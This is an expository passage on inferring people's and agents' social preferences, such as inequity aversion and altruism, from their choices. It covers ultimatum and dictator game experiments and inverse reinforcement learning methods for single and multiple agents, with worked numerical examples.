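The organizers fitted several models as examples for the competitors, including inequity aversion. The best of them assumed that people switch between simple rules, such as maximizing their own payoff, maximizing the joint payoff, helping whoever has less or reducing the difference, and it had no utility function. Rational self-interest was the most common rule and accounted for about half of the choices. The models were ranked by how well they fit the games the organizers used to build them, which tends to favor flexible models. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than success on the second set of games would be.

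Two of the random games resembled small ultimatum games in which models of inequity aversion predict frequent rejections. Fewer than 10 percent of second players rejected. In earlier experiments, 45 percent rejected a similar offer in Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's study, but only 9 percent did in Charness and Rabin's. The organizers suggest that the other games in the session explain the difference. Falk and colleagues' participants played four similar games, all of which favored the first player. The other two experiments mixed games that favored different players, so people may have expected the inequalities to even out, or may not have thought that someone was treating them unfairly.

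The Zurich types fit the lower figure. A responder rejects an 8 to 2 split when λ is below −0.25, which corresponds to a w below −1/3. The behindness-averse students, with a w of about −0.44, would reject it, but the altruistic types, who make up 90 percent of the sample, would accept because their negative reciprocity is too weak to push w that low. Because Bruhin and colleagues' students also made choices in a wide mixture of games, their estimates might predict rejections well in a similarly varied session but badly in one consisting only of ultimatum games.

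### Inferring several motives from two options

In an ordinary dictator game, each dollar the dictator gives away raises the recipient's payoff and, up to an equal split, narrows the gap between their payoffs. Altruism and dislike of being ahead therefore lead to similar choices. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) separated these motives using dictator games with two options and each payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5 points, which gives 625 possible games. In some of them, helping the other player widens the gap or doesn't lower the dictator's own payoff.

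They analyzed the choices with Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates it after every choice. The new probability is proportional to the old one times the probability that someone with those preferences would have made that choice. As a simplified example, suppose a chooser has an η of 1 and is equally likely to be selfish, to be a linear altruist with a λ of 0.5, or to be inequity-averse with an α of 0.4 and a β of 0.375. The chooser first chooses 4 points for each player over 5 for themselves and 1 for the other player. Then, in a choice where they get 1 point either way, they give the other player 5 points instead of 2.

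| Preference | Chance of first choice | Chance of second choice | Probability after first choice | Probability after both choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 27% | 50% | 18% | 17% |
| Altruistic | 62% | 82% | 41% | 65% |
| Inequity-averse | 62% | 23% | 41% | 18% |

The first choice is evidence against selfishness, but only the second can distinguish between the other two preferences, because it helps the other player while putting the chooser further behind.

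Stanley and colleagues had 73 students alternate between making choices and predicting others' choices. They compared 526 utility functions using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The best-scoring function had seven parameters: separate weights on one's own payoff, the other's payoff, being behind and being ahead, plus three exponents that let sensitivity grow faster or slower than the amounts. The Fehr and Schmidt function ranked 292nd, and Andreoni and Miller's ranked 255th. No single function suited everyone. When the researchers allowed two functions, the second was a better fit for 37 of the students.

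Extra parameters are useful only if the data can determine them. To check this, the researchers simulated choosers with known parameters and estimated those parameters from each chooser's decisions in 60 games. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.86 for the weight on the other's payoff, 0.71 for the weight on being behind and 0.60 for the weight on being ahead, but below 0.4 for two of the exponents. A single student's estimates are therefore rough, although group averages can still be informative.

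On average, choosers disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assume. A third of them put a negative weight on the other player's payoff. Among those who put positive weights on both payoffs, the researchers report that people valued their own payoff about nine times as much as the other player's on average. A few people with tiny altruism weights must have inflated that average, because this group put about 76 percent of their combined weight on their own payoffs, a ratio of only three to one. The students played for points and received course credit, so they may choose differently with real money.

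### How well people read each other's motives

The students' predictions show what they believed about others before seeing their choices:

| Average weight | Choosers' own preferences | Predictors' initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Other's payoff | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Predictors correctly expected choosers to care mostly about themselves, but underestimated how much. They were wrong about inequality, expecting choosers to mind being behind and slightly enjoy being ahead. Predictors' beliefs were not significantly related to their own preferences, although Blanco and colleagues' correlations had suggested a relationship.

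In a separate experiment, 83 people repeatedly predicted the choices of four computer-controlled players with fixed preferences. A model that updates beliefs over a continuous range of weights described their predictions better than models that ignored either earlier beliefs or new evidence. It also outperformed more than 15,000 models in which people sort others into a few types, even though the computer-controlled players did come in four types. This is consistent with the Zurich results, because three types may be enough for a researcher to predict a group's behavior even if people judge individuals on a continuous scale.

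### What a game without strategy leaves out

In a binary dictator game, as in any dictator game, the researcher doesn't have to know what the chooser expects the other player to do. The researcher can also vary the payoffs freely to separate altruism from dislike of inequality, which is much harder when every change also affects the chance of rejection.

The disadvantage is that the results don't show how the chooser would behave when others can respond. Suppose the method correctly finds that someone is a linear altruist with a λ of 0.5. If this person is a proposer who can offer 5 or 2 out of 10, they value an equal split at 7.5 and the 8 to 2 split at 9. They offer 2 if they think the chance that it will be accepted is above 83 percent, and 5 otherwise. To predict the offer, a researcher also needs to know the proposer's beliefs, which could come from questions like those Bellemare and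 colleagues asked. Researchers also can't learn about reciprocity from choices with a passive partner, because the partner has done nothing to repay.

Stanley and colleagues' design didn't completely remove strategic motives either. The students met the same partners repeatedly, switched roles and could look up how likely they were to meet again. A selfish student could therefore have been generous to encourage generosity in return. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that many choosers may have cooperated more than they would have with someone they would never meet again. The estimated weight on the other player's payoff may partly reflect self-interest, and measuring how much would require choices between partners who will not meet again.

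## How inverse reinforcement learning works when agents respond to each other

Machine-learning researchers also try to infer preferences from behavior, usually for agents that act many times in changing situations. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches an agent and infers its reward function, a utility function that assigns a number to each action in each situation.

### Learning one agent's rewards

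The observer starts with demonstrations, which are records of what the agent did in each situation. They show the agent's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action in each situation. The observer then makes an assumption about the agent's rationality, for example that it always maximizes its total reward. A computer searches for rewards that would lead such an agent to behave as the demonstrations show.

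*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes how the rationality assumption has changed. The first methods, from the early 2000s, looked for rewards under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods assume a form of logit choice, so the observer can look for the rewards that make the demonstrations most probable, much as economists do when they estimate α and η.

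Many reward functions fit the same behavior. If every reward is zero, any behavior is optimal. Adding a constant to all rewards, or doubling them, doesn't change which action is best. With logit choice, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling the precision η, so the observer has to fix one of them to estimate the other.

Another ambiguity, reward shaping, arises when an agent acts several times. Suppose a commuter walks from home to the office, sometimes passing a café. An observer could add 3 to the reward for arriving at the café and subtract 3 from the reward for leaving it. If the commuter values later rewards as much as immediate ones, every route to the office is worth the same as before, so the observer can't tell from the walks whether the commuter enjoys arriving at the café. More generally, the observer can assign any number Φ(s) to each situation s and add γΦ(s′) −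 Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the weight on rewards one step later. In a game with a single move, shaping amounts to adding a constant.

The observer can sometimes resolve such ambiguities by watching the agent in other environments. If the café became the commuter's final destination, the extra 3 points would start to matter.

### Behavior does not reveal both reward and rationality

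Observing an agent in more environments doesn't help identify its reward function if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns rewards into behavior, including the person's biases. They prove that for any reward function and any behavior, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

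Take a responder who accepts 5 dollars out of 10 and rejects 2. All these pairs produce that behavior:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Inequity aversion with an α of 0.5 | Chooses the best action |
| The same numbers with the opposite sign | Chooses the worst action |
| The responder's own money | Chooses the best action, except that anger leads to rejecting anything below 3 |
| 1 for whatever the responder actually does, 0 for anything else | Chooses the best action |
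| 0 for everything | Ignores rewards and follows a fixed rule |

Choosing the simplest of these pairs probably wouldn't select a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behavior. A program that only reproduces the behavior needs just a few extra lines to describe a pair like the last two in the table, so these absurd pairs are among the simplest. Reversing the signs in a sensible pair also adds almost nothing to its length. A sensible pair is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes. This part of the argument is less formal than the first theorem, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.

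The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which can't be learned from observation. Logit choice with a positive η is one such assumption, and it rules out someone who tends to choose the worst action. But it doesn't settle whether anger is part of what a responder wants or a bias that interferes with it. An economist who models anger as a taste for punishment could make all the same predictions as one who treats it as a loss of self-control, yet disagree about what the responder values. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people must share some normative assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

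### Rewards that explain an equilibrium

When several agents interact, each agent's best action depends on the others' policies. For a selfish proposer, an offer of 2 is a good choice only if responders will accept it. To infer rewards from the offer, the observer has to assume something about how the players respond to each other.

A common assumption is that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, so each player's policy is a best reply to what the others actually do. This implies that players have correct beliefs about each other's behavior, an assumption Manski criticized economists for making. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) study the set of all reward functions that would make the observed behavior an equilibrium, and show that this set can include rewards that define very different games.

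Freihaut and Ramponi's example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hunting stag succeeds only if both do it. Suppose an observer sees both hunt stag. For this to be an equilibrium, each hunter must like that outcome at least as much as hunting hare while the other hunts stag. The observer can infer nothing else about their rewards. The table shows a stag hunt with invented payoffs and two other games that Freihaut and Ramponi give as compatible with the observation. The first number in each cell is the first hunter's reward.

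| First hunter, second hunter | Stag hunt | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the stag hunt, it is also an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt hare. That isn't an equilibrium in game A, where each hunter does better hunting stag whatever the other does. In game B, it is an equilibrium for one to hunt stag while the other hunts hare. Hunters with these three sets of rewards could therefore behave very differently in future, even though they all hunted stag while the observer watched.

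Multiple equilibria make the problem worse. A single agent's optimal policies all earn the same total reward, but different equilibria of a game can have different payoffs. In the stag hunt, for example, each hunter gets 4 in one equilibrium and 3 in the other. So even an observer who knew the rewards exactly might not know which equilibrium the players would choose next time. Data requirements also grow quickly. In Freihaut and Ramponi's sampling method, the number of observations needed is proportional to the product of the players' numbers of actions, which is 121 for two players with 11 actions each.

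Freihaut and Ramponi propose assuming logit choice instead of perfect best replies. A logit player has only one reply to a given policy, but the game can still have more than one equilibrium, contrary to their claim that logit choice makes it unique. In the stag hunt above with an η of 10, two hunters who almost always choose stag are in equilibrium, and so are two who almost never do.

Logit choice also leaves much of the reward function unknown. The probabilities show only how much better one action is than another on average, given how the other player behaved. According to Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Freihaut and Ramponi's paper shows that an observer sometimes can't even tell from the compatible rewards whether a game is cooperative, with players benefiting from each other's success, or purely competitive, with players losing by it.

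### What random errors can explain

In a quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about each other. Each player adds a random error, zero on average, to the value of each action and picks the action with the highest total. Logit choice results when the errors are independent draws from one particular distribution.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that without such restrictions, the theory fits any behavior in which players sometimes choose each available action. Under logit choice, for example, a selfish responder never rejects 2 dollars more than half the time. But suppose responders reject 2 dollars 70 percent of the time. A researcher can still describe them as selfish by assuming that they make no error about the value of accepting, and that their error about the value of rejecting is:

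- +3 with probability 0.7
- −7 with probability 0.3

The error is zero on average, since 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7. With probability 0.7, rejecting seems worth 3 dollars, so the responder prefers it to 2 dollars.

Giving both errors the same distribution doesn't solve the problem if the errors can depend on each other. Suppose the error about accepting is equally likely to be anywhere from −5 to 5. The error about rejecting is 3 higher, or 7 lower if adding 3 would give a number above 5. Both errors then have the same distribution, but rejecting still looks better 70 percent of the time. Haile and colleagues extend the proof to games with any number of players and actions. They assume that players' beliefs about each other match observed behavior, then find suitable errors for each player separately.

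Researchers therefore learn little from a good fit in one game unless they have reasons to restrict the errors. If errors are independent and have the same distribution for every action, a better action must be more likely than a worse one. Logit choice is even more restrictive, especially in games with more than two actions per player. Haile and colleagues mention a matching pennies experiment in which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected independent, identically distributed errors but fit the data by adding risk aversion. A researcher who finds a similar misfit in a bargaining game might add concern for others instead, but different assumptions about errors could explain the same data.

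Haile and colleagues recommend testing quantal response equilibrium across related games while restricting how the errors can differ between games. For example, a researcher might assume that the errors stay the same when the payoffs change, and check whether behavior changes as the theory predicts. Haile and colleagues don't conclude that the theory is wrong.

### What a fixed offer leaves unknown

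Bergerault and colleagues study what an observer can learn by taking part in the game. One player, the leader, commits to a policy. The other, the follower, knows the policy and makes a logit choice. The leader knows the follower's precision η but not the follower's rewards, and wants to learn enough about those rewards to choose a good policy.

The follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome. In the ultimatum game, the responder is the follower, and the features could be the responder's money and the amount by which they are behind. The unknown weights are then w on money and −α on being behind. Each policy of the leader gives one equation for every reply b other than a baseline reply b₁:

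(ψ(b) − ψ(b₁)) · ω = (1/η) · ln(P(b)/P(b₁))

Here ω is the list of weights, ψ(b) is the list of average features when the follower chooses b, and P(b) is how often the follower chooses it. The right side comes from observed behavior. The leader can solve for all the weights only if there are as many independent equations as weights, which is the rank condition. A single policy gives one fewer equation than the follower has possible replies, so solving for d weights from one policy requires at least d + 1 replies.

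A responder can only accept or reject, so each offer gives one equation. Rejection leaves both players with nothing and is the natural baseline. For offers of 5 and 2 out of 10, the equations are:

5w + 0α = (1/η) × log odds of accepting 5

2w − 6α = (1/η) × log odds of accepting 2

If every offer is 5, the observer can learn w but not α, however many responders accept. Adding offers of 2 lets the observer solve for both. The same equations recovered η and α from two acceptance rates when w was fixed at 1. Estimating a third weight, β, on being ahead would also require offers above 5.

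The leader can't infer some of the responder's rewards, whatever the leader does. A responder who enjoys receiving a generous offer, whether or not they accept it, replies just like one who doesn't, because the enjoyment adds the same amount to the reward for accepting and the reward for rejecting. This doesn't matter to a leader who only wants to predict replies, so Bergerault and colleagues don't try to recover the exact rewards. They measure how much the leader loses by choosing the best policy for the estimated rewards instead of the true ones.

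By this standard, not knowing α can greatly reduce a player's payoff. Suppose a selfish proposer has only ever offered 5 and is considering offering 2. With w = 1 and η = 1, a selfish responder accepts 2 about 88 percent of the time, which would earn the proposer 7.05 on average. A responder with an α of 1 accepts it about 2 percent of the time, which would earn 0.14. Both responders accept 5 equally often, so offering 5 earns 4.97 on average from either, and the proposer can't tell which one they face, even after a million offers of 5.

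Bergerault and colleagues prove a more general version, in which leader and follower each have two actions and the leader has always used the same policy. Suppose that in one game, the follower prefers their own first action if the leader chooses the leader's first action more than half the time, and their second action if the leader chooses it less often. In another game, these preferences are reversed. If the leader's policy is to choose each action half the time, the follower is indifferent in both games and chooses each action equally often, so an observer could not tell which game they are playing, even with infinite data.

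The leader earns 1 whenever the follower chooses the follower's first action, so the leader should always choose their own first action in one game and never in the other. When η is 2, the right policy earns 0.73 on average and the opposite policy earns 0.27. Any one policy's average earnings in the two games add up to 1, while using the best policy for each game would earn 1.46 in total. The leader must therefore fall short of the best policy by at least 0.23 in one of the games.

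The proof uses two games selected to suit the leader's policy, so it shows a worst case. If the leader had chosen the first action 60 percent of the time, the follower would have chosen their own first action 55 percent of the time in one game and 45 percent in the other, and the leader could have told the games apart with enough data. A single policy can also be enough to tell games apart when the follower has many possible replies.

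### Choosing offers for what they reveal

Bergerault and colleagues propose an active method that chooses policies to learn about the follower. It begins with a warm-up that covers a range of the leader's actions. After each later reply, it finds the weights that make all the replies so far most probable, then picks the policy that should reveal the most about the weights that are still uncertain.

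To compare policies, the method uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the replies depend on the weights. In the ultimatum game with w known, one reply gives the following information about α:

(η × gap)² × P × (1 − P)

The gap is the amount by which the responder would be behind, and P is the chance of acceptance. For a responder with an α of 0.5 and an η of 1, the values are:

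| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Information about α |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 0 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 73% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 27% | 7.1 |
| 1 | 5% | 2.9 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.7 |

An offer of 4 reveals little about α because almost everyone accepts it and the gap is small. An offer of 0 has the largest gap, but almost everyone rejects it. The standard error of α is roughly one over the square root of the total information, so 100 replies to offers of 2 give one of about 0.04, compared with 0.24 for offers of 4. The best offer depends on α, so the method revises its choice as it learns. If α were 0.1, for example, an offer of 0 would reveal the most.

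With d weights and K replies after the warm-up, the leader's expected loss is at most proportional to √(d/K), ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as many replies roughly halve this bound. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no method, even one that chooses its policies adaptively, can reduce the worst-case loss at a faster rate.

However, the guarantee requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with η. A very precise follower almost always gives the same reply to a given policy, so its choices show which reply it prefers but not how strongly, whereas occasional mistakes make the strength of the preference easier to measure.

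The main experiment simulates poaching in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. Rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules, and poachers choose one of 23 places. The poachers' reward has three features: how well the rangers cover a place, how valuable it is, and the product of the two. Bergerault and colleagues compared the active method with randomly chosen patrols and with methods that learn from a fixed expert patrol policy. After 1,600 poacher actions, the active method roughly matched or beat all of them. It had a clearer advantage over the fixed-expert methods when rangers used the estimated rewards for new goals, such as protecting particular areas. The warm-up made little difference.

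On the rangers' original goal, the best method with a fixed policy did nearly as well as the active one. Fixed patrols may have done so well because the poachers have 23 places to choose from, so their replies to a single patrol policy give 22 equations for only three weights. In a second simulation, which is closer to the ultimatum game with a fixed offer, only one of the leader's actions reveals anything about the follower's reward. The active method learned the reward quickly, while methods that chose policies at random did not, and they fell further behind as the number of uninformative actions grew.

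The simulated followers behaved exactly as modeled, but real responders may not. If the features leave out a responder's real motive, such as feeling insulted, the active method will produce a precise but wrong estimate of the weight. The simulated followers also don't think ahead, whereas a selfish responder might reject early offers of 2 to get better ones later.

### Compared with the strategy method

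The strategy method also reveals how responders react to offers that proposers rarely make. Someone who states a reply to every offer from 0 to 10 provides the equations for offers of 5 and 2, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose which offers to test. In the example with an α of 0.5, replies to the five offers below 5 together provide about twice as much information about α as a single reply to an offer of 2, assuming that the errors in the replies are independent. A person who first decides on a minimum acceptable offer and then fills in the replies doesn't make independent errors, so the real advantage is smaller.

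An advantage of the active method is that responders react to real offers, whereas the strategy method may overstate α. But if an algorithm chooses the offers, nobody has treated the responder unfairly, so the active method may measure dislike of inequality reasonably well but miss the wish to punish. Telling responders that a person made the offer would be deceptive. With the strategy method, human proposers can choose the actual offers, and responders still say how they would react to offers that proposers rarely make.

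### An agent that is still learning

All these methods assume that the agent already knows how to get what it wants, apart from errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. A learner repeatedly chooses actions and sees the rewards, while an observer sees only the actions and tries to infer the rewards.

The researchers first assume only that the learner has no regret, meaning that the average amount it loses by not always choosing the best action falls to zero over time. The observer can then learn which action is best by predicting that it is the learner's latest action, which works almost as well as the learner's own choices. But the observer may learn nothing else, because a learner who always picks the first of several actions has no regret whether only that action is rewarding or all of them are equally rewarding.

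The observer can learn more if the learner makes logit choices based on its current estimates of the rewards and those estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough. Early mistakes then matter less over time, and the observer can calculate differences between rewards from how often the learner chose each action. As in ordinary IRL, the observer still has to fix the constant that could be added to every reward, for instance by assuming the rewards add up to a known number. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of time, the observer's average error falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The guarantee becomes much weaker if the learner rarely chooses some actions.

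A proposer who learns from experience which offers responders accept is an agent of this kind. After trying an offer often enough, the proposer knows roughly how often responders accept it, so the observer has reason to use the actual acceptance rate.

Suppose responders always accept an offer of 5 but accept an offer of 2 only 40 percent of the time. With a precision of 1, a selfish proposer who has learned these rates offers 5 instead of 2 about 86 percent of the time, because offering 5 earns 5 − 0.4 × 8 = 1.8 more on average. A proposer with a β of 0.5 values the 8 to 2 split at only 5, so the difference is 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 3, and this proposer offers 5 about 95 percent of the time. An observer who knows the precision can therefore tell the two proposers apart.

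The observer has to wait until the proposer has learned enough, which may take far more rounds than an experiment allows, as it did in the simulation that van Damme and colleagues describe. The guarantees of Abdel Sadek and colleagues also apply only to a single learner whose rewards stay the same. If responders are learning too, or reject low offers to influence the proposer, the average reward for an offer of 2 changes while the proposer is still learning it.

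## Recovering altruism separately from an agent's own goals

The rewards an observer infers from people who act together mix what each person wants for themselves with how much they care about the others. A cook who often hands tomatoes to a colleague may want the colleague to do well, or may just like a clear counter. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, work out when an observer can tell the two motives apart.

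### A reward with two unknown parts

In their model, each agent has an own reward r, which depends on the current situation and the agent's own action. The agent maximizes a total reward that also includes the others' own rewards:

R = r + λ × (average own reward of the other agents)

With two agents, this is linear altruism, except that the observer has to infer r as well as λ. If every agent has a λ of −1, the agents' total rewards always add up to zero and the game is purely competitive. If each of n agents has a λ of n − 1, they all have the same total reward and the game is fully cooperative.

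In this model, a partner's reward depends only on the situation and the partner's own action, so an agent can affect it only by changing the situation the partner faces next. Altruism therefore affects behavior only through what others can earn later. For example, handing a colleague a tomato earns him nothing until he cooks it.

Suppose Anna can pass a tomato to a colleague or keep it, and keeping it is worth nothing to either of them. Passing it earns her r and lets the colleague earn v later. If her choices follow a logit model with a precision of 1, the log odds that she passes it are r + λv.

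The tomato is worth 2 to Ben, and Anna passes it to him 73 percent of the time, so r + 2λ = 1. Many pairs of r and λ satisfy this equation. The table shows four of them, and what each implies when Anna works with Cara, to whom a tomato is worth 4:

| Anna's own reward from passing | Anna's λ | Passes to Ben | Passes to Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 73% | 88% |
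| −1 | 1 | 73% | 95% |

However long the observer watches Anna with Ben, she could still be spiteful and like passing tomatoes, or altruistic and dislike it. The observer can separate her altruism from her own liking for passing by also watching her with Cara. If she passes to Cara 88 percent of the time, then r + 4λ = 2. Combining this with the equation for Ben gives λ = 0.5 and r = 0.

### What a second group reveals

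The example assumes that the observer already knows what a tomato is worth to Ben and Cara. In practice the observer has to infer this from their behavior, which also depends on how much they care about their own partners. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the observer can still infer both under certain conditions.

Their theorem covers n + 1 agents who play in groups of n. The agents are in a quantal response equilibrium with the same precision, which the observer knows. The observer sees each agent in at least two groups. If a rank condition holds for each agent's two groups, the observer can use unlimited data to recover every λ exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant. Three groups can be enough, because each leaves out only one agent. For example, with three cooks who work in pairs, the observer needs to see all three pairs.

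The rank condition deals with reward shaping, the ambiguity in the example of the commuter and the café. The reward that shaping adds to an action depends on where the action is likely to lead, which depends on what the partners do. The condition holds if the two groups of partners change the consequences of the agent's actions so differently that the only shaping that fits the agent's behavior with both groups is adding a constant. Two groups that behave identically don't satisfy it.

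An observer who knew every λ would still need the second group to rule out shaping, and not knowing λ adds no further requirement. Suppose the observer has the wrong λ for Anna. Changing her own reward could make up for the error with Ben, but the same change would not work with Cara. The observer could instead rescale what Ben and Cara want, but would then mispredict their behavior in their other pairings. The proof rules out such adjustments one at a time, then states without proof that no combination of them would work.

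The theorem also requires the partners' average reward to vary between situations, a condition the paper doesn't state. A game with only one situation satisfies the rank condition, but nothing Anna does in it can affect what her partner earns later, so she behaves the same whatever her λ is.

### Two ways to estimate λ

With limited data, an observer can only say which rewards are more plausible. Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods that can both combine demonstrations from several groups.

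The first method assumes a quantal response equilibrium. For each candidate set of own rewards and λs, a computer finds the equilibrium and calculates the probability of the demonstrations under it. This is slow. The stag hunt also showed that a game can have several such equilibria, although the paper says there is only one. If the computer finds an equilibrium other than the one the agents are playing, it may reject the correct rewards. The theorem avoids this problem because it only requires each agent's policy to be a logit reply to the others' observed policies.

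The second method first uses the demonstrations to infer each agent's policy, which is how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. It then scores candidate rewards by how nearly optimal those policies would be, given what the other agents do. One version measures how much an agent could gain by switching to its best policy, and the other measures how far the agents' policies are from logit replies.

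In the second version, suppose Anna passes the tomato 62 percent of the time. Under one candidate, her logit reply would be to pass it 62 percent of the time, so the distance is zero. Under another, it would be 88 percent. The distance is then:

0.62 × ln(0.62/0.88) + 0.38 × ln(0.38/0.12) ≈ 0.22

A candidate's plausibility falls exponentially with this distance, at a rate the researcher chooses. At a rate of 10, the second candidate is about a ninth as plausible as the first if both were equally plausible beforehand. In a larger game, the method adds up each agent's distances over all situations and uses the total for the agent who fits worst.

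Villin and Dimitrakakis say that their method needs no assumption about rationality. It allows agents to depart from equilibrium, but it still favors rewards under which they come close to making logit choices with correct beliefs about each other. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether their measures capture human irrationality.

### Tests with simulated agents

The researchers first tested both methods on randomly generated games with 512 situations and five actions. Four simulated agents played in groups of three, with λs drawn at random from −5 to 5. Each method received 200 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among all four. The table gives the average squared error in λ, on a scale where 1 is the error of random guessing:

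| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first, distance from logit replies | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policies first, gain from switching | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 0.040 | 0.059 |

Two existing methods, which the researchers adapted to the altruism model but not to several groups, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

The equilibrium method did surprisingly well with one group, given that a single group can't identify λ. The theory assumes that the observer knows nothing about the rewards in advance, but in the experiment all own rewards were between 0 and 1, and the methods initially assumed that most were small. This probably ruled out many of the alternatives. In a related test with a very weak starting assumption, estimates of the agents' own rewards were no better than guessing. The simulated agents also played exactly the kind of equilibrium that the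 method assumes. With four players per game, the method was less reliable and got worse with more data. It was also slow, taking about 103 minutes for the four groups, compared with about six for the most accurate method.

An error of 0.024 is small only relative to the wide range of λ. If random guessing means drawing a λ from −5 to 5, its average squared error is about 16.7, and 0.024 of that corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6. The strongly and moderately altruistic students in Bruhin and colleagues' Zurich experiment differed by about 0.7 when they were ahead, so an error of this size would make the two groups hard to tell apart.

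The second experiment tested whether the estimates were good enough to build a helpful partner. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen modeled on the video game *Overcooked*. One was rewarded for cooking soup, one for delivering it, and one for both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, with λ values between −0.25 and 0. The methods inferred the chefs' own rewards from 1,000 demonstrations.

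The researchers then replaced one chef in a pair with an artificial partner that maximized the inferred rewards. They could set the partner's λ anywhere from hostile to altruistic. The remaining chef pursued only their own true reward, and the researchers compared this chef's performance with what it would have been if the partner had known everyone's true rewards. Averaged over all levels of altruism, the error was 0.025 when the inferred rewards came from all three pairs of chefs and 0.330 when the same method used data from only one pair.

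An existing method called MAMQL, which also learned from one pair, had an error of 0.450. As the researchers raised the partner's intended altruism, the chef did no better and sometimes did worse. A partner that is wrong about what a chef wants can do more harm by trying harder to help. For example, if a chef blocks the pot out of spite and the method wrongly infers that the chef enjoys this, an altruistic partner would help keep the pot blocked, even though the chef wants soup.

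The researchers set the partner's λ themselves, so the better partners' success depended on good estimates of the chefs' own rewards. The estimates of the chefs' λs may not have been precise enough to show which chef was the most spiteful. The reported error was 0.008. If the guesses again came from the range −5 to 5, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.26, which is as large as the whole range of the chefs' λs.

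### What human partners would change

All of these agents were simulated, which is common in this field. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) uses synthetic choices and simulated traffic. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses two simulated cases to test a method for inferring how agents weigh different values. Simulations let researchers compare estimates with the true rewards, but simulated agents satisfy assumptions that people may not.

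One assumption is that agents know each other's own rewards, which Villin and Dimitrakakis consider reasonable for people who know each other. But Anna's behavior depends on what she thinks a tomato is worth to her colleagues. If she has a λ of 1 but thinks tomatoes are worth half as much to them as they are, an observer who uses the true values will estimate a λ of 0.5. The students in Stanley and colleagues' experiment misjudged how others felt about even simple divisions of points.

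The model also assumes that an agent's λ is the same towards everyone, which is what allows the observer to compare groups. Reciprocity breaks this assumption. Suppose Anna gets no reward of her own from passing tomatoes. Ben has often helped her, so her λ towards him is 1. Cara hasn't, so it is only 0.25 towards her. The log odds of passing are then 1 × 2 = 2 with Ben and 0.25 × 4 = 1 with Cara. An observer who assumes a single λ solves:

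r + 2λ = 2

r + 4λ = 1

The solution is λ = −0.5 and r = 3. Anna wishes both colleagues well, but the observer infers that she is spiteful and loves passing tomatoes. More data from the same two pairings would only make the observer more confident in this conclusion.

A third partner could expose the error. If a tomato is worth 3 to Dan, the observer predicts that Anna will pass him one with log odds of 1.5, or a probability of 82 percent. If she passes tomatoes to him much more or less often than that, no single pair of r and λ fits all three partners. But λ can also change with the same partner. The strong altruists in Zurich, for example, valued the other player's payoff more if that player had just been kind. Similarly, some responders reject an offer from a person but accept the same offer when it is determined by dice. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest letting altruism depend on past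 events in future work.

The model also leaves out inequity aversion, and its results would be hard to extend to that case. An observer who knows each person's own rewards only up to a constant can't tell which of two people is better off, so it is unclear whether α or β applies.

### When own payoffs are known

Games for money make part of the problem easier, because the experimenter knows what each player earns. Suppose passing something to Ben costs Anna 1 dollar and gives him 2. If she cares about her own money and his, the log odds that she passes it are η(2λ − 1), where λ is the weight she gives his money relative to her own and η is how strongly the payoffs affect her choice. If it gives him 4 dollars, the log odds are η(4λ − 1). If she passes it 50 percent of the time in the first case and 73 percent in the second, λ is 0.5 and η is 1, so the experimenter can estimate both with only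 one partner. Money also gives all players' payoffs the same unit and a known zero, so the experimenter can tell who is ahead.

A player may still give for reasons other than concern for the recipient. If a dictator feels bound by a norm of sharing, Villin and Dimitrakakis's model counts that feeling as part of r. An experimenter who sets r equal to the dictator's money will wrongly attribute the gift to λ. Varying how much the recipient gains can help separate the norm from altruism, since someone who follows a fixed rule about how much to give up has no reason to respond to the recipient's gain.

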